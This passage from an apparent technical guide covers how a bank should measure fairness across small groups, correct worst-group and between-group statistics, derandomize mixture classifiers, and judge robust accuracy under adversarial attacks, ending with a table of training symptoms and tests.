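| People in the group | Standard error (points) | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
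| 50 | 4.2 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.3% to 12.0% |

For a true positive rate, $n$ counts only the people with positive labels, who can be a small part of the group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) audits fairness corrections to a vendor's early-warning system. One group in its test data had 42 people, and the reported rates imply that only 18 of them had positive labels. After one of the corrections, the group's true positive rate was 67%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 88%.

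### The highest of many error rates

If a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 20 groups of 50 people, the highest measured rate will average about 18.5%. In 39% of such audits, at least one group will have ten or more errors, and its ordinary 95% interval will exclude the true rate.

The group with the highest error rate is often the worst only by chance. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) studies coverage (how often sets of predictions contain the right answer) rather than error rates. When each of four groups had its own threshold, the group that most often had the lowest coverage did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with 25% by chance alone. Measurements of improvement should therefore also follow one fixed group. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* follows the group that was worst before the search for a better prompt began.

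The bank has to correct for the number of groups if it looks at all 20 and then claims that a particular one has a high error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by 20, which raises $z$ from 1.96 to 3.02. The interval for a group with ten errors then widens from 11%–33% to 8%–41%.

Before accepting a model, the bank can require the upper end of every group's ordinary interval to be below its limit. No correction is necessary, because a group whose true error rate is above the limit has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, however many other groups there are.

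Good models fail this check when the groups are small. With a 20% limit on the error rate, a group of 50 passes only if it has four errors or fewer. A model with a true error rate of 10% in all 20 groups would almost never pass, but it would almost always pass with 500 people in each group.

Measures of the spread between groups have the same upward bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six of these measures by simulation, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and all six were too high on average. They correct the variance between groups exactly by subtracting the average squared standard error. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the uncorrected variance gives a standard deviation of about 5.7 points between groups, when the true value is zero.

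Bootstrapping, which resamples the test data many times to get an interval, adds the sampling noise a second time. In that simulation, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction. Subtracting both layers of noise raised the coverage to 99.7%. On Adult, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. This correction is for the variance, so it can't be used to fix an estimate of the worst group's error.

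### Gaps that are too small to see

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test for a gap in acceptance rates to the size of the group. If the counts of acceptances and refusals inside and outside the group are all at least 30, the test uses the usual normal approximation. Otherwise it adds 1 to each count, draws many plausible pairs of rates from the resulting distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For the original eight loan applicants, the measured gap is 50 points, but this interval runs from roughly −20 to 80 points.

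Their calculations also show that the test can miss a disadvantage in a small group. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs nine refusals before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, even a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members before the test detects one.

An auditor could easily misuse this test, because a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* scores each group by the distance between zero and the group's interval, so any group whose interval includes zero scores zero. This is sensible during training, where it avoids reacting to noise, but as a standard for acceptance it would reward a bank for testing on few people. The bank should instead require the whole interval to be within the permitted gap, and treat a group too small to meet this requirement as unresolved.

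The bank should also choose its type of interval in advance. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026), two kinds of bootstrap interval and a Bayesian interval each gave a different set of significant effects for the same model and data.

### Randomised classifiers

The guarantees for a randomised classifier apply to averages over its random choice of model. The bank can check these averages without sampling, by measuring each component model's rates and weighting them by the mixture's probabilities. But each applicant's decision depends on which model is drawn, so two people with identical forms can get different answers, and so can one person who applies twice.

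*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) compares ways of turning such a mixture into one fixed model. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the mixture accepts an applicant with features $x$. The usual method accepts everyone with $a(x) > 1/2$. If $a(x) = 0.51$ for everyone, it accepts all applicants instead of the 51% that the mixture accepts on average.

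A hash function avoids this by turning each applicant's features into a fixed number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 that looks random. The bank accepts if $a(x) \ge u(x)$, so the same form always gets the same answer, while the rates over many different forms stay close to the mixture's. With four rates to preserve and 10,000 equally common forms, the paper's bound puts every rate within about 4.5 percentage points of the mixture's with 95% probability.

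No method of replacing the mixture with a single model works if many people have the same features and the models in the mixture give them different predictions. In the earlier example with identical application forms, no single model could match the worst-group error of a random draw between two policies.

Thresholding did poorly on three of six datasets in a test that matched true positive rates between groups. On the Law School test data, it changed the fairness gap by up to 11 points, compared with 3 for hashing. The hashed model also followed the mixture much more closely than the best single checkpoint did in that task, which had 24 constraints. On tasks with fewer constraints, Cotter and colleagues had found the best checkpoint about as good as a mixture, so that checkpoint is worth trying first.

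Hashing may give similar people different answers. Changing one digit of a reported income can reverse a decision, so a refused applicant can keep editing the form until the bank approves it. The bank can give similar applicants the same $u(x)$, but the rates then move further from the mixture's. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) uses a hash that gives two people different values with a probability equal to the distance between them, so similar people are more likely to get the same answer. Any of these methods produces a new model, so the bank has to count its decisions again.

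### Accuracy under attack

The bank can't count the errors on perturbed inputs exactly, because attacks can miss some of them. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 550 of 1,000 photographs correctly under a cross-entropy attack and 530 under a margin attack, but only 510 under both attacks. Its robust accuracy on these photographs is at most 51%. For new photographs, this bound has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and no confidence interval accounts for the changes that both attacks missed.

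A stronger attack can also change which model looks best, as it did in the earlier trial where CIFAR-10 models were trained against margin attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse when tested with AutoAttack.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) discusses one cause of overestimated robustness, rounding errors in the gradient of cross-entropy. Another cause is careless testing. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute a false sense of security to mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attack implementations under the same conditions, so an engineer can choose one that is known to work.

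The engineer should increase the number of steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, then add a margin attack and one that needs no gradients. Running the attack with no limit on pixel changes is also worthwhile, because if accuracy doesn't drop to zero, the attack is broken. Low accuracy under attack is enough to reject a model, but high accuracy is weaker grounds for accepting it, since only a proof that no allowed change causes an error would be conclusive.

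### From symptom to test

Several faults are easier to recognise from their pattern during training than from the final rates.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives everyone the same decision | Refusing everyone satisfies a parity limit, and the penalty has outgrown the training loss | Count acceptances at each checkpoint and find where they collapse. Retrain with penalties set by the true rates |
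| The model meets the smooth constraint but violates the true rate | A few extreme scores balance the averages, or many scores are close to the cut-off | Plot each group's scores around the deployed cut-off, then remove the most extreme scores and recompute the smooth constraint |
| The multipliers keep oscillating | The adversary's step is too large, or no single model is a stable solution | Cut the adversary's step size tenfold. If the swings only become slower, evaluate a mixture of saved models |
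| Worst-group loss falls while worst-group error rises | The model improves its scores on some examples while others cross the cut-off | List the decisions that changed between two checkpoints. If there are more than sampling error would explain, set the group weights by error rates |
| The last checkpoint is far worse than the best | Oscillation or overfitting | Plot training and validation error together. Both swing if training is oscillating. If the model is overfitting, only validation error rises |
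| Accuracy falls sharply under a new attack | Gradient masking, or too few steps in the old attack | Rerun the old attack with ten times the steps. If accuracy barely changes, try an attack that needs no gradients |
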